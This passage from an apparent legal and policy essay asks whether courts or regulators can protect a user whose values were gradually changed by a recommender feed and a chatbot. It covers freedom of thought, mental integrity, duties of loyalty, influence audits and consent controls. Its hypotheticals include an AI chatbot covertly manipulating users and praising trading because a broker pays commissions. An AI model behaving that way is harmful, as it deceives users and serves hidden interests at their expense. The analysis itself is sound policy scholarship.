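Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that courts should decide cases like these under general law. In his view, the wrong in an assault or a fraud doesn't depend on the tool, so courts can apply centuries of experience to each new technology. He warns that legislators act out of fear, know too little about where a technology is going and listen to whoever lobbies hardest. In 1919, for example, New York limited the hours of women who operated lifts, to protect their health. Some of the women complained that the real purpose was to give their jobs to men.

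Dickinson also cites Mississippi's recent age-verification law for social media. Bluesky, a small competitor of the big platforms, stopped operating in the state because of it. Meta's settlement raises a similar concern, because Meta has a financial reason to want the same restrictions imposed on YouTube and TikTok.

K.G.M.'s case supports Dickinson's argument well. A jury applied ordinary negligence law to autoplay and recommendations before Congress had passed any law on these features. The main legal obstacle was Section 230, itself a technology-specific statute, which he notes gives online businesses a protection that offline ones don't have.

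He accepts that AI can make fault hard to prove and describes several existing solutions. A court can presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without it. It can also impose strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. These solutions would help a plaintiff who can't explain why a neural network did what it did, but they wouldn't help Ana, because she lacks a recognised injury, which a court requires before it considers fault.

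Dickinson would probably say that she should lose. He writes that only people injured by someone else's wrongful conduct are entitled to compensation, and that private insurance is the better way to handle other losses. This view has some merit. If courts awarded damages for altered values, they would have to decide which values a person should have kept, and parents, churches and novelists might all become defendants.

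He could add that the list of recognised injuries isn't fixed. American courts recognised no general right to privacy until the twentieth century, when they developed one case by case, partly in response to an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis about intrusive newspapers and cameras. Courts could develop a similar protection against certain kinds of preference change, starting with the clearest cases and correcting themselves as they went.

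But that process depends on people who feel wronged. Someone whose photograph appears in an advertisement without her permission knows about it and is angry. Many of K.G.M.'s generation are unhappy with their habits, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that many young people think social media is bad for them but feel unable to quit. Ana will never bring the first case because she approves of what happened to her.

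The same difficulty affects Dickinson's view of manipulative design. He thinks that fraud and consumer law can deal with outright deception, such as fake countdown timers, and that customers can respond to merely annoying tactics by going elsewhere. That works for a pushy checkout page. But a feed that gradually leads users to like it may neither deceive nor annoy them, in which case lawsuits and competition would put little pressure on the company to change it.

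## A right to freedom of thought

An American court would probably reject Ana's claim because US law doesn't treat a change in someone's values as an injury. The human right to freedom of thought might cover such a change. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights both guarantee this right, along with freedom of conscience and religion. Some scholars want courts to interpret freedom of thought as protecting people from having their thoughts and values altered without consent.

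### An absolute right that courts rarely use

Both treaties separate what goes on in a person's mind, which lawyers call the *forum internum* or inner forum, from what the person says and does. A state may restrict speech or religious practice if it has a strong enough reason, such as public safety, but it may never interfere with thought, even in a national emergency.

More than 100 national constitutions also recognise the right, according to *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report by the UN's independent expert on freedom of religion or belief. International courts and committees have hardly used it. The UN's Human Rights Committee has come closest to applying it in a 2003 case from South Korea, which had offered prisoners better treatment and a better chance of parole if they renounced communism. The Committee found that this violated the Covenant.

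In *Riera Blume v. Spain* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights avoided deciding what counts as interfering with a mind. Catalan police had handed suspected cult members over to their families, who kept them in a hotel for ten days while specialists tried to "deprogramme" them. The Court held that Spain had unlawfully deprived them of their liberty, and saw no need to consider Article 9. A court could not decide Ana's case on the same basis, because nobody locked her in.

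Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, explains why courts have never had to work out when influence on someone's thinking becomes unacceptable. Before the internet, privacy had some natural protection because spying on people was slow and expensive. Thoughts were even safer, since outsiders couldn't read them and even their owners couldn't fully control them.

They haven't settled what a thought is either. The legal scholar Nita Farahany, whom Shaheed consulted, would limit the word to rich mental content and leave out emotions, inclinations and preferences. The right would then not protect Ana's taste for trading, though it might protect her new conviction that ambitious people deserve more respect. Other experts reject this division because emotions influence what people are inclined to think.

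### Protection against being changed

In 2014, the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed a human right to mental self-determination. They distinguish direct interventions, such as a drug slipped into someone's drink, from indirect ones that work through what a person sees, hears and understands. They argue that direct interventions are generally wrong without consent, while indirect ones are legitimate unless there is a particular reason to object, such as their bypassing the person's control over her own thinking. Ana's clips reached her through her eyes and ears, so she would have to give a particular reason for objecting to them.

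The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre says that *‘Freedom of thought is freedom from manipulation’*, a line The Breaker used as the title of an interview. The psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones warns in The Conversation's *Freedom of thought is under threat* that people who turn to the right as it stands may find it hollow and without any clear definition. According to Cheong, he also regards thinking as partly collective, because people work out their ideas by talking to others. If so, the inner forum may extend beyond a person's own head. Ana, for example, is still making up her mind when she asks her chatbot whether to move to another city.

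Yildirim-Vranckaert (2024) argues that microtargeting, which uses people's data to tailor messages to them individually, can threaten their right to construct their own identity. "Identity" describes Ana's case better than "thought" does, because her picture of who she was changed more than any single idea she held.

Shaheed's report was the first attempt within the UN system to set out the whole right. He suggests it may have four parts: people need not reveal their thoughts, nobody may punish them for their thoughts, nobody may alter their thoughts in impermissible ways, and states should foster conditions in which people can think freely. The impermissible ways could be coercion, direct changes to the brain, or manipulation. He presents these as proposals from scholars and other experts, and they don't bind any court. The Covenant's drafters said that coercion should not include "moral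 or intellectual persuasion".

European governments had raised similar concerns two years earlier, in the Council of Europe's *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019). The Council, which is separate from the EU, is the organisation behind the European Convention. Its Committee of Ministers warned that finely personalised persuasion could affect people's "cognitive autonomy" and their right to form opinions. It also noted that companies use personal data to train software that predicts and shapes preferences. But the declaration is not binding, and the ministers left the line between persuasion and manipulation to be settled by public debate.

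### Cheong's case for applying it to AI

Cheong defines AI manipulation as subtle, covert influence on people's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without their full awareness. The definition requires neither intent nor harm, and it expressly includes influence that builds up over repeated conversations. She leaves out intent because many people contribute to a chatbot's behaviour, including those who wrote its training data, trained it or later adapted it, and their combined work may produce a harmful tendency that nobody planned.

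She thinks chatbots can reach further into people's thinking than search engines or social media because users bring them half-formed ideas and private doubts. Her paper is about systems that talk to their users, so it covers Ana's chatbot but not the software that ranked Ana's clips. But her reasons for ignoring intent apply equally to a feed.

But the definition is so broad that it covers a chatbot explaining compound interest to Ana, which also changes what she believes in ways she can't fully trace. Cheong accepts that nobody could eliminate manipulation in this sense. She wants large AI companies to set up review boards, like those that vet university experiments on people, to keep checking how a system affects its users' control over their own thinking. This makes the right a reason for continuing oversight, which is more realistic than letting every user sue over every undetected influence.

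### When nothing can justify an interference

With most human rights, a court asks whether the state interfered and then whether it had a good enough reason. With an absolute right such as freedom of thought, a state that has interfered has no defence. If judges decided that influence as mild as autoplay interferes with thought, a government could never run a campaign that gradually made smoking look unattractive, however many lives it saved. Judges would avoid that result by holding that hardly any influence counts as interference, so the right would still prohibit brainwashing but probably wouldn't cover a social media feed.

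Cheong would therefore give up the claim that freedom of thought is absolute. She suggests that courts apply different levels of scrutiny, as US courts do with speech. Courts would consider how powerful the speaker is, what interests are at stake, whether people can get information elsewhere, and how their thinking might suffer. Ana would have a stronger claim against a dominant platform than against a small app with many rivals.

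Governments could abuse the same flexibility. Shaheed describes camps in Xinjiang that the Chinese government reportedly promotes as a way to "cleanse hearts" of extreme religious ideologies. If courts can weigh freedom of thought against other interests, a government can argue that national security outweighs it, which is the kind of argument absolute protection exists to rule out.

European courts may not have to choose between these positions. The ban on torture is also absolute, but states need only take reasonable steps to stop private people from mistreating one another. On the same model, a state could never reprogramme Ana, but it could weigh costs and benefits in meeting its duty to protect her from a company.

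### Reaching a private company

Ana can't take the owner of her feed to the European Court, which hears complaints only against states. She would have to argue that her government failed to protect her. Such an argument succeeded in *A. v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A stepfather had repeatedly beaten a boy with a cane, and an English jury acquitted him because the law allowed "reasonable chastisement". The Court held the UK responsible because its law had not protected the boy adequately.

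The judges in that case had evidence of bruises. They would probably give a government much more freedom in dealing with a risk as uncertain as Ana's, and an EU government could cite the AI Act and the Digital Services Act as proof that it had acted.

It could also argue that Ana was asking for a new right. The Court interprets the Convention in light of social and technological change, but Andorno (2025) points out in *Analysis of the existing European human rights framework* that the Court will not derive a right that the Convention did not originally include. Ana could answer that freedom of thought has been in the Convention since 1950 and that only the threat to it is new. Her argument seems the better one if she can show real interference, but weak if she is complaining about influence in general.

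Governments can act without waiting for such a case. ODIHR's *Freedom of Thought and AI* (2026), a policy brief from the OSCE, Europe's main regional security organisation, recommends mandatory human rights impact assessments throughout an AI system's life. But some of the people Shaheed consulted warn against letting states define the ideal conditions for free thought, because a government could use that role to justify controlling the media. Requiring a company to test its feed carries less of this risk than dictating which ideas it shows.

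### Did the feed interfere with Ana's thoughts?

Shaheed lists four things a court might consider when deciding whether an influence has become manipulation. They give a mixed answer for Ana.

She freely agreed to use the feed but had no idea that it might change what she cared about, so her consent was hardly informed.

The test for concealment is whether a reasonable person would be aware of the intended influence. Most people know that a feed is designed to keep them watching. No one intended the change in Ana's values, so the test fits her case badly.

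The company knew what held Ana's attention, while she knew almost nothing about how it chose her clips. Unequal power has mattered to the European Court of Human Rights before. In *Larissis v. Greece* (1998), it let Greece punish air force officers for trying to convert airmen under their command, but not for trying to convert civilians. The officers' rank made it harder for the airmen to walk away. Ana could close her app whenever she liked, so her position was somewhere between an airman's and a civilian's.

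Experts disagree about whether an influence must cause harm to violate the right. Some think harm only makes a violation worse, so an influence could violate the right even if it did the person good. This view would help Ana a great deal, because her case under the AI Act fails for lack of significant harm.

Even a sympathetic court would still need a baseline to show that the feed caused the change.

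### Speakers and willing listeners

The people who made the trading clips have a right to express themselves, and Ana has a right to watch them. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) extends this reasoning to chatbots. It argues that people's right to information protects what AI systems produce, even without a human speaker, and that "we protect speech precisely because it is powerful". On this view, a chatbot's ability to change minds is no reason to restrict it.

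The chatbot's own rights are a weaker basis for objecting to regulation than the interests of companies and users. *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026) gives philosophical reasons to doubt that chatbots can hold a moral right to free speech.

Cheong also starts from the right to receive information but reaches a very different conclusion. She argues that since nobody can stop a thought by force, the most effective way to control thinking is to control the information people receive. She therefore bases the listener's right on freedom of thought instead of treating it as a by-product of the speaker's freedom. A listener can then have a claim against whoever controls the information she receives. In *Conversational AI and Human-Centered First Amendment*, Cheong (2026) adds that most chatbot companies manage conversations without promoting a particular viewpoint, so rules on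 transparency and reducing harm don't burden their freedom of expression.

This is persuasive when a rule gives users more information. If the company had to show Ana how her feed had changed over six months, she would learn something useful without losing any clips. It is less persuasive when a rule removes clips she wants to watch, because the state would then be controlling what information she receives in the name of her freedom to think.

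### Brain devices and ordinary screens

As of early December 2026, no international court appears to have held that a feed or chatbot violated anyone's freedom of thought. Spain's Constitutional Court came closest in 2019, when it struck down a law that let political parties collect people's political opinions online. According to Shaheed, the court saw microtargeting as a threat to "ideological freedom". That reasoning covers influence through content, but the judges were reviewing a law, so nobody had to prove that a message had changed a particular voter's thinking.

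A related right protects mental integrity, which some scholars understand as freedom from significant interference with one's mind without consent. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes this right, and its wording isn't limited to brain devices. But when Shaheed wrote his report, the courts had not said whether the right covers manipulation.

Chile has gone further in protecting the brain itself. A 2021 amendment to its constitution requires technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and gives special protection to brain activity and "the information derived from it". Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* describes the first major test. In 2023, the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a US company, to delete brain data its headset had recorded from Guido Girardi, a former senator who helped initiate the amendment.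 The order shows that a constitutional right can apply directly to a private company, although some commentators think ordinary privacy law could have achieved much of the same result.

The Emotiv case concerned a device and the data it stored. Ana wears no headset, and her clicks are not a recording of her brain. If a court protected them because they derive loosely from brain activity, it would have to extend constitutional protection to records of everything she does, including her shopping lists. She might have a stronger claim under the general wording on mental integrity, which isn't limited to devices, but the court in Emotiv didn't apply that wording to a feed. A bill with more detailed rules was still before Chile's Chamber of Deputies in April 2026.

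UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It includes freedom of thought among its principles but is non-binding (UN News, 2025). In the draft that Andorno quotes, neurotechnology means tools that directly measure or affect the nervous system. The draft also covers some data from other technologies, such as eye tracking and typing patterns, if someone could use it to interpret a person's mental state. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* describes guidance on using neural data in recommender systems and marketing. This guidance would apply if Ana's earphones read her brain signals and passed them to the feed, but not if the feed chose the same clips from her viewing history.

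The difference is hard to defend from Ana's point of view, since an ordinary feed might change her more than a headset would. But it gives officials a clear boundary, because a device that reads brain signals is much easier to identify than a feed that alters values.

### Giving Ana her old mind back

If Ana did win, a court could order the company to delete what it knew about her, as Chile's court did with Girardi's data. The feed would start again with no record of her interest in trading. She would probably search for trading clips that evening, and within a week the feed would look much as it did before.

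The court couldn't order anyone to restore her old values, because freedom of thought also protects the ones she has now.

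## Proposed duties of loyalty, influence audits and user controls

A safeguard for people like Ana has to work before the change is complete, and it can't depend on their complaints. Legal scholars have proposed a duty of loyalty that would limit how companies use their power over users, whether or not a user can prove an injury. Regulators could require companies to measure how their products change people, and companies could ask users in advance which kinds of change they will accept.

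### What a loyal company could not do

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, has power over another person's affairs and may not use it for private gain at that person's expense. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued on his blog, Balkinization (2014), for treating online companies as "information fiduciaries". Under ordinary contract law, a company can use people's data against their interests unless its terms of service rule that out, and it can often rewrite the terms. An information fiduciary could not use people's data against their interests, even if it had never promised not to.

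Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog would extend the duty from data to everything a company lets people see and click. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), they explain that loyalty can mean obedience, as when a lawyer obeys a client she thinks is making a mistake, or serving someone's best interests, as when a trustee spends a teenage orphan's money on housing instead of the sports car the orphan wants. Richards and Hartzog choose the second meaning for digital companies, because users have much less knowledge and power than the companies.

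The choice affects whether a company would be loyal to the 36-year-old Ana if it sent her more trading clips. It would be loyal if its duty were to obey her, since she wants the clips. If it had to serve her best interests, sending them might be disloyal even while she was content.

*A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (Richards, Hartzog and Francis, 2023) turns the duty of loyalty into a model state law. A company could still make money from its users, but it could not process data or design technology in a way that conflicts with their best interests. A conflict exists when the company takes a disproportionate share of the benefits, given the risks to users.

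Several features of the model law suit slow changes in what people want. The risks it covers include loneliness, missed opportunities and "attention theft", so lost evenings with friends could count. The duty grows with a user's exposure, which depends partly on how long the relationship has lasted. The test concerns reasonable users as a group, so nobody has to show that the feed changed Ana in particular. Her consent would not excuse the company, just as a diner's consent would not excuse a restaurant for serving unsafe food.

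The hard part of applying the test is weighing the company's benefit against the user's risk. Suppose Ana now watches 50 minutes a day more than she did at first, and advertisers pay 20 cents for each extra hour. The company gains about €60 a year. A judge would have to decide whether €60 is disproportionate to the risk that Ana loses touch with her friends, with no common unit for comparing the two. Richards and colleagues also give two versions of the test, and only one requires the benefits to be "significantly" disproportionate.

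Only users could sue for breach of the duty, and Ana wouldn't sue. But another user who regretted her own two years could, and if she won a redesign of the feed, the redesign would protect Ana too.

The duty would probably be stricter for Ana's chatbot, because she tells it about job offers and private doubts. Hartzog (2023) told the US Senate that lawmakers should demand more loyalty the more exposed people are to language models. A chatbot would clearly be disloyal if it praised trading because a broker paid its maker a commission. The case is harder if Ana had asked for encouragement, since the model law puts her interests above her instructions.

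US lawmakers have adopted the word "loyalty" more readily than the duty itself. A federal privacy bill that left committee in 2022 but never passed had a title called "Duty of Loyalty" yet no general rule against conflicts of interest. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws enacted by mid-2026. Public Citizen's bill tracker, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, lists a 2025 North Carolina proposal under "Duty of Loyalty".

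### Users or shareholders?

The law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen are the best-known critics of the proposed duty of loyalty. In *Symposium*, a summary of their argument, they point out that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders. What is good for users will often be bad for shareholders, because advertisers are the only customers who pay. Khan and Pozen don't see how a company could put users first without giving up advertising based on users' behaviour, and Balkin has said he does not demand that companies give it up.

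Tuch replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that the critics have confused two duties. The company would owe loyalty to its users, while its directors would still owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Directors have to pursue profit within the law, so a new legal duty on the company only narrows what they may do. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already owe fiduciary duties to the clients they advise, and they also have shareholders.

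Tuch seems right about the law. The economic half of the objection is harder to answer, because nearly everything that changed Ana also made money. A duty of loyalty that only stopped the company from selling her data would leave her feed the same. Stopping the company from ranking clips by how long they keep people watching might cost it much of its revenue, and its lawyers would fight for years for the narrower reading. Tuch accepts that a strong duty could force large changes in how these companies operate, and thinks those changes might be desirable.

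In their full article, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Khan and Pozen also worry that the proposal encourages complacency about the power of the largest platforms and distracts lawmakers from stronger measures. If Ana's feed had five serious competitors, for instance, she might have found one that suited her better. But competition wouldn't necessarily protect her from slow changes in what she wants, since rivals could compete to be the most absorbing.

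A more recent argument uses shareholders' interests to support loyalty. Serwin, Richards and colleagues, in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, argue that Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, already obliges directors to oversee how a company uses data and to protect the company from foreseeable liability. After the verdict for K.G.M., this duty could include examining how a feed affects its users. But directors owe the duty to the company, so Ana could not enforce it.

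### How an influence audit could work

A duty of loyalty is hard to enforce if nobody knows how a feed affects people. An influence audit would measure this by comparing users of the ordinary product with a holdout group on a neutral version. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the closest measure in current legislation, a bill that would require makers of companion chatbots to carry out safety audits to protect children. The bill passed the state Senate 39 to 0. Its audits would be narrower than an influence audit, which would also look for changes in healthy adults.

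The company would invite new adult users, whom the feed had not yet changed, and randomly assign those who agreed to one version or the other. Because both groups would consist of volunteers, a difference between them couldn't come from who volunteered.

An outside research body would survey both groups when they joined and every three months for two years. It would ask how much they valued things such as status, friendship, security and learning, and how they had spent the past week. It would survey them again six months after the trial ended and everyone had the same feed, to see whether any difference had lasted.

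If the survey covered ten values, an audit designed to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in any of them would need to start with about 4,400 people in each group, assuming that 40 percent dropped out. If 1.3 percent of those invited agreed to take part, as in one of the Meta trials, the company would have to invite nearly 680,000 people. Only a large platform could invite that many, so the duty should probably apply only to platforms above a certain size.

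Choosing the neutral version is the most awkward decision. Carroll and colleagues used a random selection of clips in their simulation, but on a real platform random clips would be so dull that many people would leave. A list of the most popular clips, the same for everyone, would be easier to watch but has its own slant. If popular clips glorify wealth, both groups could come to care more about money, and the audit would show no difference. The report to the regulator should therefore give both the change within each group and the gap between them.

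The regulator could respond in steps, provided that a second group of new users showed the same result.

| Gap between the groups on any value | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Under 0.1 standard deviations after a year | Publish the result |
| 0.1 to 0.2 after a year | Test which feature is responsible and tell all users |
| Over 0.2 after a year, or at least 0.1 six months after the trial | Also switch that feature off unless a user asks for it |

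A shift of 0.2 would move a typical user from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile. The thresholds are judgement calls, and they would apply in both directions, so the operator of a feed that made people care more about friendship would have to report that too.

However, averages can mislead a regulator. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024), an essay on AI and paternalism, gives examples from consumer policy. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people without self-control problems than on people with them. Home energy reports save people money on average, yet some people would pay not to receive them. An audit should therefore also report how widely the changes vary between users, and whether they are concentrated among people who were lonely or short of money when they joined.

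The audit puts its participants' privacy at risk. To find out whether a feed changes people's values, researchers have to record those values, and the answers may reveal religious or political beliefs. A company that obtained the answers could target people more precisely, so it should never see individual responses. Data collection on this scale also conflicts with the model loyalty law, under which companies may collect only what they strictly need for the service or for another legitimate purpose. Lawmakers would have to specify that an audit is a legitimate purpose.

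Participants would have to agree to two years on a feed they might not like, but could leave at any time. The researchers would need to keep surveying those who left. They would also have to tell participants that the study concerned values, which might make some people watch themselves more closely.

An audit can't show whether the feed changed Ana. But if an earlier group had shifted towards valuing status by 0.12 standard deviations in a year, the company would have had to tell her so when she signed up at 34, while she still judged such things by her old standards. She might have joined anyway, just as people use many products that carry warnings.

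### Letting people say how they may be changed

An audit treats every lasting shift in preferences alike, even though users welcome some of them. Someone who joins a language app, for example, may hope to start caring about Portugal. Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin make a similar objection to training systems with penalties for such shifts. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, they argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, so a system has to learn which preferences people want to have.

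One person dislikes mushrooms but wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that followed his current tastes would never show him a mushroom recipe, so he would be stuck with a preference he would rather lose. Another person may love a film and be embarrassed about it. The two need opposite treatment, but a record of their clicks would show only one dislike and one like.

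Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system that could predict how a recommendation would change someone should ask that person's permission before making it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn people about a film's content before they watch it. A system could also show people what it has inferred about them. If it has inferred that a user loves 1970s musicals, she can say whether she has a lasting taste for them or just watched a few one weekend.

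A workable consent rule would require the platform to ask permission when the mix of clips changed substantially, since nobody can predict what one clip will do to one person and asking before every clip would be too disruptive. In her third month, Ana might learn that a third of her clips were now about trading, up from none, and that an audit had linked this pattern to caring more about status. She could let the share keep changing, hold it at that level or return to her earlier mix. Unlike an off switch for autoplay, this would give her control over the direction of her feed.

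The obvious objection is that a feed can shape the answers too. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with permission. They say nobody knows how easy this would be, though meta-preferences are generally more stable. Ana might well choose in her third month to keep the number of trading clips the same, but by her twentieth month she would probably agree to more.

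Companies could make the settings harder to erode by asking the main questions on the first day, before the feed has had any effect, and showing people their original answers whenever they change them. They could also wait 30 days before applying a request to loosen a limit. Ana's younger self could then influence later changes but not block them, whereas Parfit's nobleman tried to bind himself for life. If the audit showed that people with the ordinary feed loosened their settings much faster than people with the neutral one, that would be good evidence that the feed was shaping the permissions it relied on.

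### Should the state decide which wants are genuine?

Many liberals will distrust all of these proposals because they think people are the best judges of their own good, or at least that officials should not overrule them. If an official can declare that Ana's love of trading is not really hers, another official can say the same about a religious conversion or a political awakening. This objection applies most strongly to the duty of loyalty, because it requires a judge to decide what Ana's best interests are.

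In his 1991 article "Preferences and Politics", Cass Sunstein challenged part of this view. He argued that a democratic government need not always respect people's current preferences, because these depend partly on existing laws, available options and past consumption. Leaving them alone is therefore not neutral. He described three kinds of case in which law may override preferences. NYU Law's *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, the abstract of a critical reply, includes two of them.

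- Citizens may support rules as voters that they would not follow as consumers. People who watch nothing but quiz shows may still vote to fund serious broadcasting, and people who can't put down a feed may vote for a calmer one.
- People may have adapted their preferences to limited opportunities or unjust conditions. Ana's indifference to her friends fits this slightly, if it is a case of sour grapes, but nobody treated her unjustly.
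- Choices that each make sense at the time may add up to a worse life. Addiction is the standard example, because the cost of stopping rises with use.

The last kind most closely resembles Ana's two years. But Sunstein meant choices that damage a person's welfare over a lifetime, and whether Ana's life is worse is the point in dispute.

Sunstein's later essay relies much more on individual choice. It is mainly about "choice engines", AI tools that learn what someone needs and recommend a car or a pension. He hopes they will correct present bias, the tendency to neglect one's future, while leaving people free to ignore the advice. He supports a presumption in favour of freedom of choice, but strong evidence that people are seriously harming themselves could override it. He also wants legal safeguards against manipulative choice engines, and he leaves open whether their designers count as fiduciaries.

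A choice engine could have warned Ana about the €400 she lost by trading, but it would have more trouble dealing with her lost friendships. Sunstein's case for intervening rests on "internalities", the harms that people do to their future selves, and he assumes that those selves belong to one continuing person. Ana's future self doesn't regard the lost friendships as a harm. If a product changes people until they no longer mind a loss, that loss is no longer counted as an internality.

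Choice engines could also change what people want. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critique of a newer Sunstein paper, argues that the greatest danger of these engines is that they work well. People may stop wanting to decide for themselves if the advice is nearly always right. An influence audit could test for this by asking users how much they value making their own decisions.

The best reply to the liberal objection is that law can regulate how preferences change without ranking the results. Election law forbids buying votes, whoever wins. Similarly, a regulator could object to a feed that changes people's preferences for profit without their knowledge, whatever they end up wanting. The audit comes close to this standard because its thresholds apply equally to shifts in any direction. User controls come closer because Ana sets them herself.

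But rules about process involve values too. Somebody has to choose which ten values the survey covers, and a regulator who left out religious faith would never learn that a feed was weakening it. The model loyalty law counts loneliness as a loss, which people who choose solitude might dispute. The approach also assumes that people should know how they are being changed and have a say in it, an assumption some religious communities would reject for their own children.

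A state can't avoid commitments of that kind, and this one is modest compared with deciding whether Ana should trade shares. It also leaves people plenty of room to disagree about her. A regulator could require the company to report the shift and ask her permission in her third month, without taking a position on her answer.
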